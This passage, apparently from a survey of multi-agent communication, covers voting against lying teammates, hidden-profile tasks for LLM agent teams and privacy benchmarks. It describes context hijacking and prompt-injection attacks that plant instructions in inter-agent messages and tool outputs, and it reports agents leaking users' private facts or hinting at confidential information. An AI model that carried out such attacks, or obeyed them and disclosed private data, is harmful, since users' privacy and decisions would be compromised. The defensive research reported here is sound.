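(ε_R + γ V_max ε_P)/(1 − γ).

Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between any two actions in the clean range, and ε_P is the largest difference in their next-state probabilities, added up over all states. V_max is the largest total reward, and γ, the discount factor, sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so that V_max is 100. If ε_R is zero and ε_P is only 0.01, the formula allows a loss of 99, which makes the guarantee almost useless in this case, though the actual loss may be far smaller.

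An action within the range of the honest messages isn't always safe either. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car. If honest messages suggest 40 and 50 miles per hour, 45 should be fine. But if some suggest passing to the left of a tree and others to the right, the median could steer the car into it.

### When few teammates know

Voting works best when many messages point to the same action, but a fact that only one teammate knows can be outvoted. Suppose a robot with nine teammates must either stay where it is or go to help an injured person. It considers messages in pairs, and a pair supports going only if it includes a true report of the injured person. If two teammates lie, then in the worst case every pair that includes a message from either of them supports staying.

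| Honest teammates who saw the person | Votes to go if nobody lies | Votes to go if two others lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 11 |
| 3 | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | 26 | 18 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 |

Going wins with at least 19 of the 36 votes. That takes three witnesses if everyone is honest and five if two teammates lie.

With one witness and two liars, staying wins by 30 votes to 6. This result meets the condition for the guarantee because some pairs of honest messages also favour staying. The guarantee only ensures that the robot does something honest messages could have led it to do, which here includes leaving the injured person alone.

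Training a team to avoid redundant messages makes this more likely. If five robots see the injured person but have been trained to send only one report, four stay silent. The receiver then has a single report, which the vote discards.

### What a second witness is worth

The three-sensor example shows how much a redundant report can be worth. Suppose sensor 3 scans properly but always sends sensor 1 a false report. When area 2 has a target, sensor 1 scans unnecessarily and the team earns 15. When area 2 has no target, sensor 1 switches off, sensor 2 scans area 1 alone, and the team loses 5. The average falls to 5, compared with 15 when sensor 3 reports truthfully and 12.5 without messages. By the break-even rule, sensor 1 should ignore the report if it is false more than a quarter of the time.

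If sensor 2 also reports, sensor 1 can scan whenever the two reports disagree. It can't tell which sensor is lying, but the team still averages 12.5. The second report adds 7.5 per step when sensor 3 lies and nothing when sensor 3 is honest. If sensor 3 is compromised on one mission in ten, the second report adds an average of 0.75 per step, so it is worth sending if doing so reduces the team's reward by less than that. NDQ's first term gives the report a value of zero because the formula takes the other messages as given and doesn't account for the chance that they are false.

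Extra messages also give an attacker more chances to interfere and an eavesdropper more to read. Suppose each report independently has a 10% chance of being false. A receiver with three reports has a 27% chance of getting at least one false report, compared with 10% for a receiver with one. But the chance that most of the three are false is only 2.8%, so a receiver that goes with the majority is less likely to be misled.

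This protection depends on how the receiver combines the reports. If eight robots report that an object is 10 metres away and a ninth reports 1,000, the average is 120 metres but the median is 10. Any sender can mislead a robot that averages its messages, so such a robot may well be safer with fewer senders. The reports also have to be independent. Three reports are no better than one if all three robots run the same compromised software.

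A team can save bandwidth by shortening each message, without stopping any robot from reporting what it saw. The gated robots used 800 bits per episode. If two more robots confirmed every message, the total would rise to 2,400 bits, still less than the 2,800 used to share everything. Having the same robot repeat a message would help only against lost messages. Farooq and Iqbal found that their robots kept 85% of their usual performance when a fifth of the messages were lost, but they report no test with false messages.

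Often no other robot can see the cell that a report describes. Four robots that each see 25 cells can together see at most a quarter of a 400-cell grid, and less if their views overlap. To confirm a report, the team might have to send another robot to look, which takes time as well as bandwidth. That is worthwhile when acting on a lie would do the team more harm than the trip. Otherwise, the receiver can use the break-even rule to decide whether to believe the single report.

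## Language-model agents deciding what to tell each other

The robots' designers decided what form a message could take. Agents built on large language models, which are programs trained to predict and produce text, write to each other in ordinary language and can pass on anything they have read. Such an agent may have access to its user's calendar, medical history and email, and it has to work out which information its teammates need. It can fail by withholding something the team needs or by disclosing something the task doesn't require.

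### The hidden profile

Groups of people often leave useful facts unsaid. To study this, social psychologists devised the hidden-profile task, which *Consilience* (2026) traces to a 1985 paper by Stasser and Titus. In the task, all members of a group know some facts that together favour a wrong answer. Each member also has private facts, and the group can find the right answer only by combining them. Nobody knows which of their own facts the others lack.

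Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose where to take shelter. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't:

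- the river is just below the bridge;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel;
- a massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts mean that the bridge will soon flood, and the last two mean that fire has cut off the tunnel. The right choice is North Hill, which still has a driveway. No single fact shows this. A private fact may be worth nothing until a teammate knows it too, like a coin that only one of two agents can see, so an agent can't tell from the truck's route alone that the route is worth mentioning.

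Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to groups of people and to teams of GPT-4.1 agents. The table shows how often each chose correctly.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The agents were better than people at using a complete set of facts and worse at assembling one.

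### Where the discussion fails

The researchers then built HiddenBench, a larger test with 65 tasks. They wrote three by hand, took five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 write 200 more. They kept the 57 of these 200 that GPT-4.1 solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only one agent's share. Across 15 models, teams whose facts were split among the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best team, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for a single agent using the same model with all the facts. Larger models, and models that reasoned better alone, did not reliably make better teams.

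The researchers selected tasks in which the shared facts mislead, so these figures exaggerate how often discussion fails in ordinary work. They are more useful for finding out why it fails. The agents might not mention their facts, or they might mention them but still draw the wrong conclusion. To distinguish these explanations, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

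| How the team communicates | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of facts and objections, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once agents had stated the facts, they nearly always used them correctly, so the main failure was in what they chose to say. Weaker teams quickly agreed on an option that the shared facts favoured. Agents in stronger teams said when a teammate's point was new to them and asked what else the others knew.

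Asking agents to share was much less effective. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy reached 36.7% when agents were told that teammates might know different things, and 46.7% when they were told to share everything. Accuracy was lower after 20 rounds of discussion than after 15. Telling one agent in four to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

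Larger teams gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one with seven. Some decline is unavoidable when a decision needs every member's fact. If each agent independently mentions its fact 90% of the time, the team hears every fact 73% of the time with three agents and 48% with seven. The larger teams did far worse than this calculation predicts.

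The third row of the table shows a simple remedy. In each of two rounds, every agent gives one or two facts relevant to the decision and one reason why the current favourite may be wrong. Each agent then sums up the strongest evidence and votes. This works without telling the agents that they know different things.

### When the facts are buried in documents

An agent in the shelter task has only eight facts, so it can easily state them all. An agent with a long contract has to find the important facts first. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, tested this on 341 problems drawn from legal, financial, medical and software material. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that together settle the decision and none of which the team can do without. They compared three conditions:

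1. One model receives all these facts.
2. The members of a team receive the facts separately and discuss them.
3. The members receive the documents that contain the facts, and have to find them as well.

Averaged over eight models, success fell 22.9 points from the first condition to the second and another 19.9 points from the second to the third. Finding the relevant facts was nearly as large a problem as communicating them. The design is strict because one silent agent can ruin the decision. Outside the experiment, evidence often overlaps, so another member may be able to supply what one leaves out.

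Park and colleagues also trained teams with a reward that depended only on the final decision. The agents learned to participate more, which brought out more of the essential facts on one set of financial problems but not on a second set that they had not trained on. Choosing which facts to share is apparently harder to learn than participating more.

### Sending facts or sending conclusions

An agent can also report its evidence in a form that is useless to its partner. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of two agents checking an order. One knows which of two connectors the customer ordered, and the other knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. The agents learn nothing from exchanging these estimates, but they would know whether the order was right if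 they exchanged the connector types instead.

In other cases, agents need to share only their estimates. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and two agents each read a different sensor that is right 70% of the time. Both sensors indicate a fault, so each agent reports a 70% chance of one. If the sensors' errors are independent, a listener can multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, and conclude that the chance of a fault is about 84%. Estimates fail in the connector example because neither connector type is evidence of a match on its own.

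In a larger version of the order task, combining the agents' estimates gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the facts to a language model gave all 60. Teams that report only verdicts or confidence levels to save space can therefore lose information that later reasoning cannot recover.

Sometimes the agent with the facts can't know which one its partner needs. Suppose one agent has a manual with 1,024 yes-or-no entries and the other has an error code. To be sure of sending the right entry, the agent with the manual has to send all 1,024 bits. If the agent with the code asks for the entry it needs, the request takes ten bits and the reply takes one. Chu and Shen tested smaller manuals with a limit of 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Asking first gave 100 correct answers out of 100, compared with 74 when the agent with the manual sent as much of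 it as would fit.

The advantage of asking first disappeared when a program packed the manual into a compact code that fitted within the limit. But a complete message can be hard to read. Given a full table of 1,024 entries in this code, Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and got all 25 only with a larger allowance for reasoning. Agents may also fail to ask. A smaller model, Gemma 4, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse than when the manual's holder sent entries unasked.

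### Contextual integrity

Making every agent disclose everything would prevent most of these failures, but it would also expose any private data the agents hold. Researchers often judge disclosures using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) lists the factors that determine this: the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, the activity it is part of, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient may properly tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor may not tell the patient's employer.

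Whether information is proper to share is a different test from whether it is relevant. A manager could plan better after reading everyone's medical records, so the records are relevant, but sending them would still be improper. The two tests often agree when agents send less detail. A colleague who draws up a rota needs to know that someone can't work on Thursday, but not that the reason is chemotherapy. In Lauffer and colleagues' terms, all the possible reasons fall into one strategic equivalence class because they call for the same rota.

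### How much agents disclose

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents on 200 negotiations in which private facts affect the outcome. In each, three to seven agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a proposal. In one task, a commissioner, Ben, needs extra electricity for a planned data centre that a confidentiality agreement forbids him to reveal. GPT-5, acting for Ben, pressed for a quick deal by hinting at a large project to come.

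In one version of the test, the agents had to work out which facts were private. In the other, their instructions listed those facts and the penalties for disclosing them.

| Model | Private facts leaked, no list | Private facts leaked, with list | Negotiations ending in agreement, no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
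| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 13.5% |

The list reduced leaks by 4 to 10 points. Most leaks were hints rather than full disclosures. With the list, for example, GPT-5 fully disclosed 5% of its private facts and hinted at another 20%. GPT-5 also judged what counted as a leak, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Juneja and colleagues found that proposals tended to meet more of a task's conditions when agents leaked more private information, which they interpret as a trade-off between privacy and success. But GPT-5 generally met the most conditions and leaked the least, so agents don't have to leak to negotiate well. Although the agents share a goal, each serves someone with separate interests, so a disclosure can hurt.

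An earlier version of the benchmark, *MAGPIE* (2025), had similar results on 158 scenarios. Two older models disclosed private information in 59.9% and 50.5% of cases despite instructions to keep it private, and teams failed to complete 71% of the scenarios. *Loose Lips* (2026) objects that MAGPIE doesn't focus on the norms of contextual integrity, and that its private facts come from the task rather than from an agent's memory of its user.

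Newer benchmarks track where information goes. *PiSAs* (2026) studies agents shared by several people in an organisation, and labels each piece of information by whether it suits the task and which users may see it. Better system design reduced leaks, but even leading models often misjudged what information was appropriate and who was entitled to it. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured a leak rate of 68.8% in messages between agents and 27.2% in final outputs. Checking only the outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations.

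*Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to treat sensitive facts as shareable after seeing other agents disclose theirs. An agent that follows a rule against disclosure when alone may therefore follow it less reliably in a group where others share freely.

### Choosing the data before any contact

An outsider who wants private data can invent a situation in which sharing it would be proper. Medical details belong in a conversation with a doctor, for example, so the outsider may claim to be one. Bagdasarian and colleagues call this context hijacking. Their defence, AirGapAgent, selects the data before the outsider can say anything:

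1. The user describes the task, such as booking a table at a restaurant.
2. One language model, the minimiser, reads the task and the user's data and picks out the items that are appropriate to share. It never sees a message from the outsider.
3. A second model talks to the outsider and has access only to those items.
4. If the outsider asks for anything else, the agent can refer the request to the user.

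The researchers made up 20 user profiles with 26 items each and tested the agents on eight tasks. An outsider asked one question at a time, either plainly or with a false story attached. These results are for Gemini Ultra on the easier part of the test.

| Agent and type of question | Proper questions answered | Private items withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, plain question | 98.9% | 94.4% |
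| AirGapAgent, plain question | 88.7% | 97.2% |
| Ordinary agent, false story | 98.2% | 45.2% |
| AirGapAgent, false story | 87.3% | 96.7% |

With this protection, proper answers fall by about ten points, because the minimiser sometimes removes an item that the task needs. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how many outsiders lie and how much harm a leak does. Suppose that proper and improper questions are equally common, and that a leak does as much harm as an unanswered proper question. On these figures, AirGapAgent is the better choice if more than about 15% of outsiders use false stories. If a leak does four times as much harm, AirGapAgent is better even if no outsiders lie.

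The share of plain, proper questions answered fell by different amounts in different models. With AirGapAgent, GPT-4's share fell by only 0.7 percentage points, but it still disclosed 13% of the private items when outsiders used false stories. The test was also easy in one respect, since each profile was a tidy list, while real emails and medical notes mix items that a task needs with items that it doesn't.

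### Data and instructions in one stream

AirGapAgent limits what an outsider can extract, but the outsider's text still reaches the second model. A language model receives its instructions, its user's documents and other agents' messages as one sequence of text. Developers train models to prioritize some parts over others, but this doesn't always work. The model can therefore treat a sentence in a hotel's message as a command, even if the sentence has nothing to do with the booking.

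Irrelevant text can reduce a model's accuracy even when no one is attacking the model, though plainly irrelevant text now does little harm to many models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added useless rules to short logic problems. Most of the models tested were stable with 32 useless rules, and several still answered every problem correctly with 128. However, the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell to 65% with 64 useless rules.

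Irrelevant text does more harm when it resembles the relevant facts. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that models reasoned for longer and answered less accurately when the distracting text was similar to the question. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to retrieve a number from a text. Dissimilar distractors had no effect, but one decoy worded exactly like the right sentence reduced accuracy from 100% to 67%, and two reduced it to 33%. Guessing among three identically worded sentences would also give 33%, so this drop may be due to ambiguity as much as distraction.

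Attackers can plant instructions in the text that agents read, which security researchers call prompt injection. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 31% of the time through messages between agents and 43% through the outputs of tools. Warnings in the agents' own instructions failed because agents read them in the same stream of text as the attacker's instructions, and the two compete. Four defences that operated outside that stream reduced the overall success rate to 4.2%.

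Filters that try to recognise planted instructions can do more harm than good. In one test in *AutoDojo* (2026), a standard set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against an undefended DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A detection filter cut this to zero, but the model's success on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

### Filters on what passes between agents

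In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) propose two filters that keep only what a given kind of task, such as planning a trip, normally requires. The filters don't try to recognise attacks.

The data abstraction filter handles the user's information:

1. The assistant requests something from the user's files.
2. A separate model receives the files and a set of rules for this kind of task. It sees neither the assistant's request nor anything the outsider has written.
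3. It removes some details and makes others less precise. A home address becomes "the Paris area", and an exact age becomes "adult".
4. The assistant receives only the result.

The language converter handles the outsider's messages:

1. A model turns each message into a form with fixed fields, such as room type and price per night.
2. An ordinary program checks every field and deletes anything that the form doesn't allow.
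3. The program replaces names with labels such as "hotel_3", so that even a hotel's name can't carry an instruction.
4. The assistant reads the completed form instead of the message.

Even if an attack misleads the model in the first step, the program in the second cannot follow the attack's instructions. Unlike retraining the wrestlers, this defence doesn't require earlier exposure to the attack. A language model writes the form and the abstraction rules beforehand from earlier conversations.

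The researchers tested the filters on ConVerse, a benchmark of 864 attacks by outside agents in travel, property and insurance. The table shows the results for attempts to obtain private data during travel planning. Coverage is the share of the task's required parts that the final plan addressed.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no filters | Attacks that succeed, both filters | Coverage, no filters | Coverage, both filters |
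|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 7.8% | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 7.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 9.2% | 90.5% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 8.1% | 83.1% | 96.2% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than a point of coverage. Abdelnabi and colleagues think the filters sometimes improved results by removing distracting material. The filters also cut the success rate of attempts to manipulate GPT-5's choices or actions from 55.3% to 3.3%, with no loss of coverage. Each filter adds a model call per turn.

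Both filters improved privacy. With GPT-5, attacks on private data succeeded 29.3% of the time with the abstraction filter alone and 20.7% with the converter alone. The converter helps because it removes the persuasive stories that draw out private facts.

The researchers also adapted AirGapAgent to this test. It let through 67.3% of privacy attacks, compared with 5.5% for the two filters on the same attacks. They attribute this to AirGapAgent sharing each item either in full or not at all, so an item that a task needs only in outline passes in full detail. That can't be the whole explanation, because 64.6% of attacks on unrelated data also succeeded. The minimiser had to judge long, mixed documents against a broad description of a trip, which is harder than sorting 26 labelled items for a restaurant booking.

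The filters can't detect whether a permitted statement is true. A travel agent can enter a false price in the price field, and the form may remove wording that would have aroused suspicion. Most of the remaining manipulation was upselling, with outsiders proposing real products that the user didn't need. Vague details such as a region, a rare allergy and the number of children can also identify someone when combined. The converter suits tasks with a predictable vocabulary much better than open-ended ones such as writing software.

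### Judging relevance before or during the conversation

A model that judges relevance while reading an adversary's text relies on the adversary for part of its evidence. When an adversary told it a false story, the share of private items Gemini Ultra protected fell from 94% to 45%. Bagdasarian and colleagues argue that better judgment can't fully solve this problem, because sharing the data might be right if the story were true. GPT-5, a much later model, still disclosed private data in 88.5% of attacks when no filters were used. Newer models may resist better, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did with planted instructions, but a plausible business request is harder to recognise as an attack than a planted command.

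Deciding relevance beforehand removes the adversary's influence on the decision, but it works best when the user has said exactly what the agent should do. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had specified the task fully and 66.7% when the user had left the most to the agent. Similarly, when AirGapAgent's minimiser was given only the general area of a task, such as health, rather than the particular errand, the share of private items withheld when asked plain questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%.

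One argument against deciding beforehand which facts to share is that relevance often depends on what others know. A filter selecting facts for the shelter task could discard the supply truck's route, which matters only to someone who has heard about the fire. Similarly, a doctor may have good reason to ask about something the patient didn't mention when requesting the appointment.

Agents can decide part of what to share in advance and the rest during the conversation. The user's side first sets which kinds of facts may be shared and in how much detail, and the other agent then chooses among them through its requests. In the manual example, a request is only a number between 1 and 1,024, so it can't contain a false story. An outsider could still ask for every entry in turn, so the limits set in advance have to cover the total shared as well as each reply.

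The agent can refer requests outside these limits to the user, as in AirGapAgent's last step. The user then has to judge the outsider's story, and people fall for false stories too. Frequent referrals would also take up the time the agent was supposed to save. Referral is therefore most useful when the limits already cover nearly everything an honest partner would ask for.
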